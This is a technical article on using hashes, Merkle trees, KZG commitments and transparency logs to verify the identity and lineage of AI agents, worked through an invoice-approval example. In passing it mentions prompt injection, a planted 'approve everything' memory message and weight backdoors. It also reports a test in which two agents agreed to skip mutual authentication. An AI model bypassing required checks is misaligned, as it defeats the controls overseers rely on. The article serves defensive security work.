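# Cryptographic commitments for verifying the identity and lineage of software agents

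## What it means to verify a software agent

A software agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf by calling a language model and a set of tools, such as a database query or a payment service. Verifying an agent means checking that the running agent is the one its developer registered and, if it is presented as a new version of an older agent, that it descends from that agent. Cryptographic commitments help with both checks. A commitment is a short value, often 32 bytes long, computed from a piece of data, that makes any later change to the data detectable. If a developer publishes a commitment to an agent's files at release, anyone who later obtains the files can check whether they have changed. It is much harder to establish that a remote machine is running those files.

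In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal that AI systems carry IDs, much as aircraft carry tail numbers. Each ID would combine an identifier with attributes such as safety documentation, a record of past incidents or the IDs of the systems from which this one came. They attached IDs to instances, each roughly one chat session, and recommended limited experiments, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people.

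The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and on whether to tie an agent's identity to specific hardware or software and how anyone would enforce that. The response was large. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk by NIST's digital identity lead, puts it at over 600 formal responses; Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on another of his talks, gives around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. Both figures seem to go back to the same official.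 The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments but gives no count. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.)

NIST followed in October 2026 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten tenets. The concept paper had left for later the case of external agents from untrusted sources, where the verifier has no access to the machine.

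### An agent that approves invoices

For example, a software company might develop an agent for approving invoices. The company registers the agent by publishing an entry with its name, its version number, a fingerprint of its files and a public key. A building-supplies wholesaler licenses the agent and runs it on its own servers, which makes the wholesaler the operator. When an invoice comes in, the agent compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note and, if they agree, sends a payment instruction to the wholesaler's bank. The bank has promised to execute instructions of up to 10,000 euros without a human signature, provided they come from version 2 of the agent, which an auditor has tested. The bank is therefore the verifier, the party that wants to know whether it is dealing with the registered agent.

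Version 2 consists of six separately stored components.

| Component | In the invoice agent | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of a language model, a file of some tens of gigabytes | When the developer moves to another model |
| Adapter | A much smaller file of adjustments to the weights, which the developer trained on old invoices | With most releases |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including the 10,000-euro limit | With most releases |
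| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the functions the model may call: find a purchase order, read a delivery note, submit a payment | When the developer adds or alters a tool |
| Runtime code | The program that sends text to the model, reads its replies and carries out the tool calls | With most releases |
| Memory | The agent's notes on suppliers and on past corrections by staff | Every working day |

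A change to any row can change which invoices get paid. Adding a zero to the limit in the system prompt raises it to 100,000 euros, and a retrained adapter could approve every invoice from one supplier. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, locate most identity-related vulnerabilities in the configuration around the model, because an attacker can inject instructions into a prompt or abuse a tool without changing the weights. Memory can affect an approval as much as the prompt does, but the developer cannot fingerprint it at release because most of it does not exist yet.

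The example is easy in one respect, because the wholesaler has the weights on its own disk. Many agents instead call a model on another company's servers, so their operators have no weights file to fingerprint.

### Four questions behind "is this the original?"

When the bank asks whether it has the original agent in front of it, it could mean any of these:

- Key: does the caller hold the private key that belongs to the registered agent?
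- Files: are the files on the wholesaler's server the ones the developer registered?
- Execution: are those files what is running now, and did they produce this payment instruction?
- Descent: does version 2 really come from version 1, as its entry claims?

A digital signature shows that a message was signed with a particular private key. The wholesaler's server holds this key, which is a secret number, and the register lists the matching public key. The runtime code uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that passes. If the message were always the same, an eavesdropper could record the signature and send it again later. The bank therefore picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and requires a signature over the nonce and the payment instruction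 together, so a signature recorded earlier fails the check.

Many agents do not get even this far. An API key or bearer token is a password-like string that works for whoever presents it, and NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that such strings therefore do not prove identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures according to which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

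Now suppose that the wholesaler switches to a smaller model's weights to save on hardware but keeps the same private key. The server signs the bank's nonce, the signature passes, and the bank pays an invoice that an untested model approved. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent can present valid credentials of the kind large firms now use while running a compromised model. Otsuka and colleagues write that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an identity (a token, a certificate) but not its content, meaning the weights and the system prompt.

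That is slightly too strong, according to their own description of SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived certificates to running processes and is among the tools NIST is considering. Before issuing a certificate, SPIRE can check, among other things, the hash of the container image (the package from which the process started), so it can verify some of the content. But the image hash does not cover weights that the process loads from a separate disk. In a set-up like the wholesaler's, the operator would also normally be the one running SPIRE.

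Leaving the check to the agent's model is also risky in practice. Kurtz and Krawiecka recount a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. The request for a signature has to come from ordinary code that the model cannot bypass.

The bank needs a way to compare tens of gigabytes of files without transferring them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and always gives the same value for the same data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Its hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf, and changing any one letter gives a hash with no visible relation to that one. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Trying candidates at random would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.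 Collision resistance is the stronger property that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Because the attacker may choose both files, a random search would take only about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still infeasible.

Which property matters depends on when the attacker arrives. A thief who wants to pass off a doctored system prompt against a hash already in the register needs a second preimage. A contractor who writes the prompt before registration has an easier task and needs only a collision: the contractor prepares a harmless prompt and a harmful one with the same hash, lets the developer review and register the harmless one, and ships the other. (With six components there are six hashes to look after. A hash tree condenses them into a single value.)

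The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes combining an agent's key with its files. Each agent would get a short-lived identity bound to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and the system would validate both the identity and the claims at every critical operation. How much the bank can rely on such a claim depends on who computes it. The wholesaler can keep the registered files in one folder, hash them faithfully whenever the bank asks, and run the smaller model from another folder. The bank would then receive correct hashes of files that were not used to approve the invoice. To confirm which files actually ran, the bank needs evidence that the operator cannot simply make up. This could come from hardware that measures what it loads, from a mathematical proof of execution, or, failing those, from tests of the model's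 answers.

A hash on its own doesn't show which earlier version an agent came from. Version 2 has the same weights as version 1 and a new adapter, but a single hash over all of its files looks unrelated to version 1's. Somebody has to record the link, and the bank needs a reason to believe the record. The link matters to the bank because a flaw found in version 1 may well be present in version 2. Chan and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned system, one that somebody has trained further, should get a new system identifier with a link to the original's. They also recognized that users could easily get around links between instances. A user who copies the text of an old session into a new one by hand gets much the same instance with no recorded ancestor.

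### Binding and hiding

When the developer publishes the hash of the system prompt, it commits to that prompt. In a commitment scheme, the committer first publishes a value $c$ and later opens it by showing the data, so that others can recompute the value and compare. The scheme is binding if the committer cannot open the same $c$ to two different pieces of data. It is hiding if others cannot learn anything useful about the data from $c$ before it is opened.

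A plain hash, $c = H(m)$ for a message $m$, is binding as long as the hash function is collision resistant, since two different openings of the same commitment would be a collision. But it is not reliably hiding. Suppose a dishonest supplier has a leaked copy of version 1's prompt and guesses that only the approval limit changed in version 2. The supplier can write out the prompt with every whole-euro limit from 1 to 100,000, hash each text, and look for the hash that matches the one in the register, which takes a laptop about a second. The supplier then knows the limit and can send invoices just below it, such as 9,900 euros for a limit of 10,000.

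To keep the supplier from guessing the limit, the developer puts a salt, a random string $r$ of, say, 256 bits, in front of the message $m$ before hashing, so that $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$. The supplier would then have to guess $r$ as well, and $r$ has $2^{256}$ possible values. To open the commitment, the developer gives the bank both $r$ and $m$. The salt has to stay secret until then, unlike the salts in password databases, which are commonly stored next to the hashes they protect. It should also have a fixed length, so that nobody can dispute where $r$ ends and $m$ begins. Collision resistance alone does not guarantee that a salted hash hides anything. The usual argument also treats the hash function's outputs as if they were random, which is a standard assumption for SHA-256.

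A system prompt often needs to be hidden, unlike weights that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues note that a prompt can contain both a user's private information and something the other party ought to know, such as a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). A hiding commitment lets the developer register such a prompt publicly without revealing it, and open the commitment only to an auditor.

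### The outsider and the operator

The value of verification depends on the attacker. One kind is an outsider without the private key, who can still read the register, intercept traffic, replay old messages and set up an impostor that claims to be the invoice agent. Chan and colleagues list two such threats. In tampering, an attacker alters an ID on its way to the recipient, and in ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to someone else. They propose encrypted connections and signatures, which are good defenses against an outsider. The outsider's best option is to steal the key, because the bank can't tell a thief who has it from the wholesaler.

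The other opponent is the operator, who holds the key and controls the machine. The wholesaler could cause problems without criminal intent. It might switch to a smaller model because it costs less to run, or raise a limit to save staff time, or an engineer might patch the prompt in a hurry. Any of these changes would leave the bank dealing with an unregistered agent. The operator can also lend the key to another firm. Chan and colleagues foresaw that IDs could be lent, and thought that damage to the lender's reputation would discourage some of this lending.

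The third threat Chan and colleagues describe, instance spoofing, is the closest to the operator's swap, in which an attacker uses a genuine ID for the attacker's own instances. They suggest countering it with existing standards that use a signature to bind an ID to a particular output. This works against an outsider, but the operator makes the signature and can sign the output of any model. They list trust in the ID's author as a separate condition and set it aside, and they leave systems that users run for themselves to later work. Within those limits, an ID can be quite informative when a large provider runs the agent and has a reputation to lose. The bank has no such provider to rely on, because the wholesaler runs the agent, signs for it and gains from the swap.

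## How a hash tree fingerprints an agent

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines the hashes of many pieces of data into one short value, called the root. A change to any piece changes the root. If the developer of the invoice agent publishes the root of a tree over all the agent's files, the bank can later check any one file against the root without receiving the others.

### Building the tree

The developer gives the agent eight leaves, one for each of its six components and one for each of two small files that are usually bundled with the weights and the runtime code. One file is the tokenizer, a table for cutting text into the units that the model processes. The other holds the sampling settings, which determine how random the model's choice of words is. For memory, the developer can include only the notes that ship with the agent.

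```
                        root
                 /                \
             N03                    N47
           /     \                /     \
        N01       N23          N45       N67
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      L0   L1   L2   L3      L4   L5   L6   L7
```

From left to right, the leaves stand for the weights, the tokenizer, the adapter, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the runtime code, the sampling settings and the starting memory.

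Before hashing anything, the developer needs an exact rule for turning each component into bytes. The same tool list can be written in many ways, each with a different hash. For example, one program puts the limit before the name and another puts it after, and 10000 can also be written as 1e4. A canonical encoding allows only one version, for instance by sorting the fields alphabetically and fixing the format of numbers.

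The encoding must also produce different outputs for different contents. If it just joined the fields, supplier 1 with a limit of 2,500 euros and supplier 12 with a limit of 500 would both become 12500. Writing the length of each field in front of it solves this. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's tool calls before they run, likewise encodes a domain label, the tool, the operation and its arguments before hashing them.

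Hashing the exact bytes is safer for text that goes straight to the model, such as the system prompt. Unicode has two ways of writing "é" that look the same on screen but may reach the model as different tokens, and a rule that treated them as equal would hide that difference.

Next, the developer puts a zero byte in front of each encoded component $d_i$ and hashes the result, which gives the leaf:

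$$L_i = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, d_i)$$

Each pair of neighbours then produces an inner node, this time with a one byte in front:

$$N_{45} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, L_4 \,\|\, L_5)$$

The four inner nodes on that level produce two more, $N_{03}$ and $N_{47}$, and these produce the root. The whole tree takes 15 hash computations. The construction, which works for any number of leaves, comes from RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates.

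### Checking the tool list

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the wholesaler's tool definitions are the registered ones. The wholesaler sends the definitions and an inclusion proof, which consists of the sibling hashes on the way up: $L_5$, $N_{67}$ and $N_{03}$. With SHA-256, that makes 96 bytes. The bank then computes:

1. $L_4$ from the definitions it received,
2. $N_{45}$ from $L_4$ and $L_5$,
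3. $N_{47}$ from $N_{45}$ and $N_{67}$,
4. the root from $N_{03}$ and $N_{47}$.

If the result equals the published root, the bank has the registered tool definitions. If the wholesaler had added a function for paying any account, $L_4$ would change, and the wholesaler would have to break the hash function to find other sibling hashes that still lead to the old root. The bank sees nothing of the runtime code or the weights except hashes.

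### Prefixes, names and the number of leaves

Without the two prefix bytes, a tree over bare files would let an attacker pass off an unregistered file as part of the agent. Suppose a contractor supplies some of the files before registration. The contractor writes a harmful system prompt $x$ and some filler $y$, then submits a 64-byte file that consists of $H(x)$ followed by $H(y)$, which a reviewer would probably take for a random key. The file's leaf is $H(H(x) \,\|\, H(y))$, which is also the value of an inner node above $x$ and $y$. After registration, the contractor can present $x$ with a proof that is one hash longer than usual and leads to the registered root.

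The prefixes put a 0x00 byte before the 64-byte file and a 0x01 byte before an inner node's contents, so their hashes differ. Cryptographers call this domain separation. The RFC Editor's specification requires it because the tree would otherwise lack second-preimage resistance.

The developer encodes each component's name together with its contents in a leaf, because the prefixes don't tie a file to its role. Suppose the starting memory consists of a sample message in which a tester tells the agent to approve everything. If a leaf contained only the file's contents, the wholesaler could load that message as the system prompt and prove that it belongs to the registered agent. With names included, the same message under the name "system prompt" has a different hash, which isn't in the tree.

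The order of the leaves needs no extra work, because $H(L_4 \,\|\, L_5)$ and $H(L_5 \,\|\, L_4)$ are different values. (Some software libraries sort each pair before joining it, which makes proofs a bit simpler but gives up this protection.)

The developer should sign the number of leaves along with the root, so that the bank never has to rely on the wholesaler for it. The RFC Editor's example tree has seven leaves, and the proof for the seventh consists of two hashes, both of which go on the left. The proof for the last leaf of a four-leaf tree has the same form, so an operator who convinces the verifier that the tree has four leaves can pass off the seventh item as the fourth. The count also lets a bank that has checked eight leaves rule out a ninth with a second tool list.

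### Large files and spot checks

The weights file, unlike the system prompt, is too large to email. If the file is 64 GiB and the developer splits it into 1 MiB chunks, there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 chunks. The developer builds a second tree over them and puts its root and the number of chunks into the weights component, $d_0$. An inclusion proof for one chunk then has 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Three more hashes connect the chunk tree to the agent's root, for a total of 608 bytes. A plain list of all the chunk hashes would take 2 MiB.

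Short proofs make spot checks possible. An auditor picks 300 chunks at random, and the wholesaler sends them with their proofs. This moves about 300 MiB over the network instead of 64 GiB. If somebody has altered a share $f$ of the chunks, the chance that a sample of $k$ chunks includes at least one altered chunk is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

| What somebody changed | Share of chunks | Chance that 300 random chunks reveal it |
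|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% | Practically certain |
| One layer out of 64 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 655 chunks | 1% | 95% |
| 66 chunks | 0.1% | 26% |
| A single chunk | 0.0015% | 0.5% |

As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about $3/f$ chunks for a 95% chance of detection, where $f$ is the fraction of chunks altered. The rule doesn't hold when only one chunk is altered, because the auditor would then need 95% of all the chunks, or about 62,000, and could reasonably request the whole file instead.

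Spot checks are therefore good at catching an operator who has switched to a cheaper model, since nearly every chunk differs and even one sample would be enough. They're a poor defense against a small, deliberate edit to the weights. A single 1 MiB chunk holds about half a million 16-bit weights. Depending on the model, that may be enough for a useful backdoor, and the bank shouldn't assume otherwise.

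Ruling out a small deliberate edit requires hashing the whole file. The developer already does this at registration. An auditor with a local copy should do it too, since a modern processor can hash 64 GiB in about a minute. So should any machine that loads the weights and must attest to them. The prompt, tool definitions and code are small enough to hash in full every time, and changing a single character in them can matter.

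The auditor also has to choose the chunks at random and keep the choice secret until requesting them. A wholesaler who knew the 300 positions in advance could keep those chunks and delete the rest.

### Other ways to commit to the same files

A hash tree is one of several ways to fingerprint an agent, and it may not be the most sensible one for a small agent. The following table compares it with three others.

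| Method | Published value | Needed to check one chunk of the weights | What else the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of the whole package | 32 bytes | The whole package | Every file |
| Signed list of file hashes | A name and a hash for each file, and a signature | The whole weights file | Names and hashes of all files |
| Hash tree | 32 bytes and the number of leaves | The chunk and 608 bytes | 19 sibling hashes |
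| KZG commitment to the chunk hashes | 48 bytes | The chunk and 48 bytes | No other hashes |

A single hash of the packed agent works for somebody who downloads all of it. But it can't show which file changed, and the developer can't let the bank check the tool list without also handing over the secret prompt. Archive formats often store timestamps too, so packing the same files twice may give two different hashes.

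The software industry has mostly settled on signed lists for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one digital signature that covers the whole list. A bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. According to the documentation of the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verifier first checks the signature and then recomputes the file hashes. The list includes the names and number of files, so the problems with roles and missing counts don't arise.

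For eight files, listing the seven other hashes takes 224 bytes and a tree's proof takes 96, a negligible difference. A tree is better when there are thousands of pieces, or when the verifier shouldn't see the full list of hashes.

No count of signed models seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how widely developers use the format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool as joint work with OpenSSF, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac and colleagues also thank contributors from Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Intel and Red Hat, and call the format ready for adoption. The number of contributors doesn't show that people sign their models or check the signatures. The format covers models rather than agents, but a developer could presumably add the system prompt and the tool definitions to the bundle, since it accepts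 several related files.

**Salted leaves.** A tree reveals less than a list, but it still leaks information. When the wholesaler proves the adapter to someone, the proof contains the system prompt's leaf, $L_3$, because the two are siblings. A supplier with a leaked older prompt needs only that leaf to guess the approval limit. Moving the prompt to another position doesn't help much, because a guesser who has all the other components can rebuild the tree for every candidate prompt and compare the result with the public root.

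The developer therefore adds a salt $r_3$ to the leaf: $L_3 = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, r_3 \,\|\, d_3)$. Each secret component needs its own salt. If they shared one, opening the prompt to an auditor would expose the others to guessing.

It's easy to get this wrong. The proof of concept in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* uses a plain hash where the formal model calls for a randomized commitment, and the paper lists this as a limitation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, do use a salt. They compute an agent's ID, which they call BAID, as

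$$\mathrm{BAID} = H(\mathrm{CP} \,\|\, H(\mathrm{Config}) \,\|\, \mathrm{UserID} \,\|\, s),$$

where CP is a commitment to the agent's program, Config may include hashes of the weights and the prompt template as well as the tool permissions, and $s$ is the salt. A single salt on the outside protects the configuration only as long as nobody opens the ID in the ordinary way. Once $H(\mathrm{Config})$ is out, guessing becomes possible again. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by relying on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the ID is correct without opening it.

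A vector commitment is a commitment to an ordered list that lets its maker open one position at a time. A hash tree is a vector commitment, and so is KZG, which uses a polynomial and is named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. KZG proofs have the same length however long the list is. The developer turns each chunk hash into a number and finds the polynomial $p$ whose values at 65,536 agreed points are these numbers. The commitment is $C = p(\tau)\,G$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and $\tau$ is a number that nobody should know. A public list of the points $G, \tau G, \tau^2 G, \dots$ lets the developer compute $C$ without knowing $\tau$.

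To prove that $p(z) = y$, the developer uses the fact that $p(X) - y$ is then zero at $z$ and therefore divisible by $X - z$. The proof is the single point $\pi = q(\tau)\,G$, where

$$q(X) = \frac{p(X) - y}{X - z}.$$

The verifier checks that $p(\tau) - y = q(\tau)(\tau - z)$ using a pairing, an operation that can compare products of hidden numbers. If $y is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, so no quotient polynomial $q$ exists. On a commonly used curve, $C$ and $\pi$ each take 48 bytes.

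KZG's set-up must keep $\tau$ secret, because anyone who knows it can divide by $\tau - z$ directly and forge a proof for any value. In practice, many people create the public list together, each adding a secret of their own, and the result is safe if at least one of them deletes theirs. KZG also isn't hiding in its basic form, so secret prompts still need a salt.

KZG's shorter proofs save almost no data for the invoice agent. In a spot check of 300 chunks, the hash tree proofs total less than 200 KiB, compared with 300 MiB for the chunks themselves. KZG is more attractive when the items are tiny or a blockchain charges for every byte.

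KZG also relies on discrete logarithms on elliptic curves being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer would break that assumption. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language news report on Root.cz, describes a preprint from late October 2026 in which researchers in Bochum claim an algorithm that computes these logarithms in subexponential time on ordinary computers. Nobody has reviewed the preprint yet, it doesn't estimate how much computation an attack on a curve in use would take, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with the algorithm. If the result holds up, it could affect both KZG and elliptic-curve signatures, including the ones developers use to sign their roots.

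The Ethereum Foundation is working to replace KZG with hash-based commitments for the Ethereum blockchain's "blobs" (bulk data attached to transactions), according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026). For an agent register that should last for many years, a hash tree seems the better choice, because it needs no secret set-up and its security depends only on the hash function.

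### Which changes make a new agent

Any change to a committed byte produces a new root, so the developer's choice of leaves determines which changes count as a new agent.

Proposals differ a lot on what the fingerprint should cover. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), it consists of a hash of the model, the name of its architecture and a version tag. Somebody could add a zero to the invoice agent's approval limit without changing any of the three. BAID covers the prompt, the tool permissions and the user responsible for the agent, so the same software licensed to a second wholesaler would be a different agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties identity to the weights alone, and more tightly than a hash does, because a secret key generates the weights. That doesn't suit an agent built on an existing language model, whose weights come from training.

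The bank relies on an audit of version 2, so the tree should have a leaf for everything that could change the audit's outcome. Some cases are still hard to decide.

To run the model on cheaper hardware, an operator can quantise it by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the file from 64 GiB to a little over 16. The quantised model will answer most questions much as before, but practically every chunk changes, so comparing the new root with the old one can't show that the two models are similar. If the developer wants to allow a quantised copy, it should make that copy itself, have it audited and register a second root. A copy made by the wholesaler ought to fail the check, since nobody has tested whether it reads invoices equally well.

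Reserialising a model changes how its weights are stored but not their values, for instance when somebody splits one large file into ten. If the fingerprint is a hash of the file, it changes too. The developer could prevent this by hashing each tensor (a block of weights) with its name, shape and number type instead. But the verifier then needs software that parses model files, and anything in the file outside the tensors goes unchecked. This is dangerous with Python's pickle format, which can contain executable code. Hashing the file as it stands is cruder but usually safer, though it produces some harmless mismatches.

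The most important sampling setting is the temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, while higher values make less likely tokens more common. An agent that rejects odd invoices when tested at zero may approve them at 1.5, so the temperature belongs in the tree. The tree should leave out the random seed because it may change with every request. If operators need to adjust a setting, the developer can commit to a permitted range and have the runtime code enforce it.

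**Memory.** If the tree included the agent's current notes, its root would change every working day, and the bank would have to keep deciding whether it still trusted the agent. It's more practical to keep the starting memory in the main tree and put later memory in a separate one. *MemMark* (2026), a scheme for tracing how an agent's long-term memory changes, commits to each recorded decision with a nonce and collects a session's commitments in a hash tree with a signed root. Even if part of the record later disappears, a verifier can check any surviving entry with its inclusion proof. The bank could then tell whether somebody had altered the recorded decisions since the session ended, but not whether the notes were accurate. If a supplier persuaded the agent to record a false note, the scheme would commit to it like any other.

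Separate leaves also make small updates easier to handle. If the developer fixes a bug in the runtime code, it can publish the eight old and eight new leaf hashes, and the bank can see that only $L_5$ differs. The bank might then accept the update without a full audit.

### What a matching root proves

Suppose two lists of components have the same root and the same number of leaves, under the same encoding. Each root is the hash of the byte 0x01 followed by two child hashes, so either the child hashes match or the two inputs form a hash collision. The same argument applies at every level down to the leaves. Without a collision, the encoded components are identical, and because different contents have different encodings, the components themselves are identical too.

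If two roots match, the committed bytes are the same, unless someone has broken the hash function. A match doesn't verify files that have no leaf, or what the machine is running. If two roots computed under the same rules differ, some committed byte differs, whether or not the hash function is secure, though the only change may be a new salt.

An attacker who wants to fit a doctored file to an existing root can try to match any of the tree's many hashes, of which the chunk tree alone has 65,536. This lowers the expected work for a second preimage from $2^{256}$ to about $2^{240}$ attempts, which is still infeasible. Finding a collision still takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.

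These numbers assume that trying inputs at random is the best method, and nobody has published a better one for SHA-256 that would matter in practice. The function processes each 64-byte block of data in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. Progress on collisions was slow for a long time. A theoretical attack on 31 steps dates from 2013, but there was no actual pair of colliding messages for that version until 2024, when *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported one found in 1.2 hours on 64 threads.

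Three papers improved the attacks in 2026. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gave a theoretical attack on 37 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps. A June preprint, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), reduced the work for 36 steps to $2^{58.1}$, which is within reach of a large computing effort, and gave an attack on 38 steps that remains out of reach at $2^{104.3}$. Its method gave an effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-512, a longer relative of SHA-256, but not on 39 steps of SHA-256 itself.

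Attacks that start from a given hash have made less progress. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, found a 55-byte message whose 20-step hash is ba7816bf…, the value that full SHA-256 gives for "abc". Such a 20-step search takes about 191 hours on one 10-core computer. According to Wain's overview of earlier work, theoretical attacks reach 47 steps, but their complexity of $2^{255.6}$ is hardly better than guessing. Wain states that the new attacks do not threaten the full function.

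The best collision attack still falls 26 steps short of the full SHA-256. Each additional step has been hard to break, though the margin shrank by seven steps within half a year after more than a decade without change. The Ethereum researchers, who want a hash function that will last for decades, preferred Keccak-256, a close relative of the SHA-3 standard. The Block reports that they wanted the largest public body of cryptanalysis and a wide security margin, and that Ethereum already uses Keccak-256, so it would not need to support another function. These are not reasons to distrust a root computed with SHA-256 today.

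A developer has reason to record the name of the hash function next to each root, because the function may later need replacing. If SHA-256 starts to look weak, the developer can hash the same files with another function and register the new root beside the old one. The developer has to do this while SHA-256 is still secure, because afterwards nobody could be sure that the files that match an old root are the original ones.

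## Registering the original

The bank can use a matching root to confirm that two sets of files are identical, but not to learn which set the auditor tested. The wholesaler can build a valid hash tree over a smaller model and a prompt with a higher limit. If the bank takes both the files and the root from the wholesaler, every inclusion proof will pass. The bank therefore needs the root of version 2 from someone else, and that party's public key from a source the wholesaler doesn't control.

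The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes public logs of agents' keys and actions. It describes an attack in which a forger creates a key pair, signs an invented record and sends the public key along with it, so the signature verifies. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which the project's own checking program mistakenly accepted a key from the record under test. Under the revised rules, a check that uses only keys from the record itself can at best return the verdict "unanchored", which means only that the record is consistent with itself.

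### From the developer to the bank

Registration of the invoice agent could go as follows:

1. The developer writes an entry with the agent's name, version number, root, number of leaves, hash function, encoding rules and public key.
2. The developer signs the entry with a release key, which never leaves its own offices. The wholesaler's server has a different key, for signing payment instructions.
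3. The registry checks the signature, checks that this release key owns the agent's name, and makes sure that nobody has already registered a version 2. It then returns a signed receipt with the time.
4. The bank later fetches the entry, along with evidence that the entry is in the registry. It checks the developer's signature with a release key that it knows from, say, the auditor's report.

The registry never needs the agent's files. This keeps the system prompt secret, but it also means that the registry does not evaluate what the files do.

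The developer could instead put the signed entry on its own website, which may be enough if it has only a few customers. But the developer could give different customers different entries, and a thief with the release key could sign a doctored version and send it only to the bank. A public registry makes this harder because everyone looks up entries in the same place. If the registry is an ordinary database, though, its administrator can still edit a row, and nobody would be able to tell.

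### An append-only log

Websites had a similar problem. A browser trusts a site's certificate because a certification authority, usually a company, has confirmed that the public key in it belongs to the site. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the site's owner may never find out. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs where site owners can look for certificates they didn't request, though it doesn't prevent authorities from issuing them.

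According to the RFC Editor's experimental specification, such a log could hold any kind of data, given some rule for what gets in. Certificates must trace back to an authority that the log accepts, which keeps out spam.

An agent registry can work in the same way. It keeps a hash tree with one leaf for each entry, in order of arrival. Each entry's text includes the agent's own root. At regular intervals the registry publishes a signed tree head, its signature over the tree's root, the number of entries and the time. The bank checks an entry against the tree head with an inclusion proof. For a million entries the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

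An inclusion proof doesn't show that the registry has left older entries alone. That takes a consistency proof, which shows that an older log is a prefix of a newer one. Suppose the bank has kept the tree head of a log with six entries and now receives one for seven. Let $K$ be the node above the first four entries, $I$ the node above the fifth and sixth, and $J$ the leaf of the seventh. The registry sends these three hashes, and the bank computes

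$$\text{old root} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, K \,\|\, I)$$

$$\text{new root} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, K \,\|\, H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, I \,\|\, J)).$$

If both results agree with the signed tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both logs, since both roots are computed from $K$ and $I$, which fix those entries. A registry that had edited, dropped or reordered one of them would need a hash collision to pass this check. A consistency proof for $n$ entries has at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, so a proof for a million entries has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

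The arithmetic is sound, but programs that carry it out can have bugs. The 1F916 Protocol Project found that its checker halved the tree size with a bitwise shift, which in some programming languages works only on 32-bit numbers. When the tree size was $2^{32}+1$, the loop stopped early and the checker accepted forged proofs of both kinds.

The log is only useful for catching a stolen release key if somebody reads it. The developer should regularly download the new entries and search them for its own name. A thief who registers a "version 3" has to do so in public, and the developer can raise the alarm. The developer should also keep its receipts, because a receipt for an entry that never appears in the log is evidence against the registry. (A registry that turns a submission away without a receipt leaves no such evidence.)

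### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest registry can show different logs to different users, which is called a split view. Suppose the thief with the release key also bribes someone at the registry. The registry then shows only the bank a second log, which is identical to the first except that it contains the doctored version 3. The developer searches the first log and finds nothing unusual. Both logs have valid signatures, and the inclusion and consistency proofs work within each. The RFC Editor's specification acknowledges the problem, leaves the solution to other documents, and concludes that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

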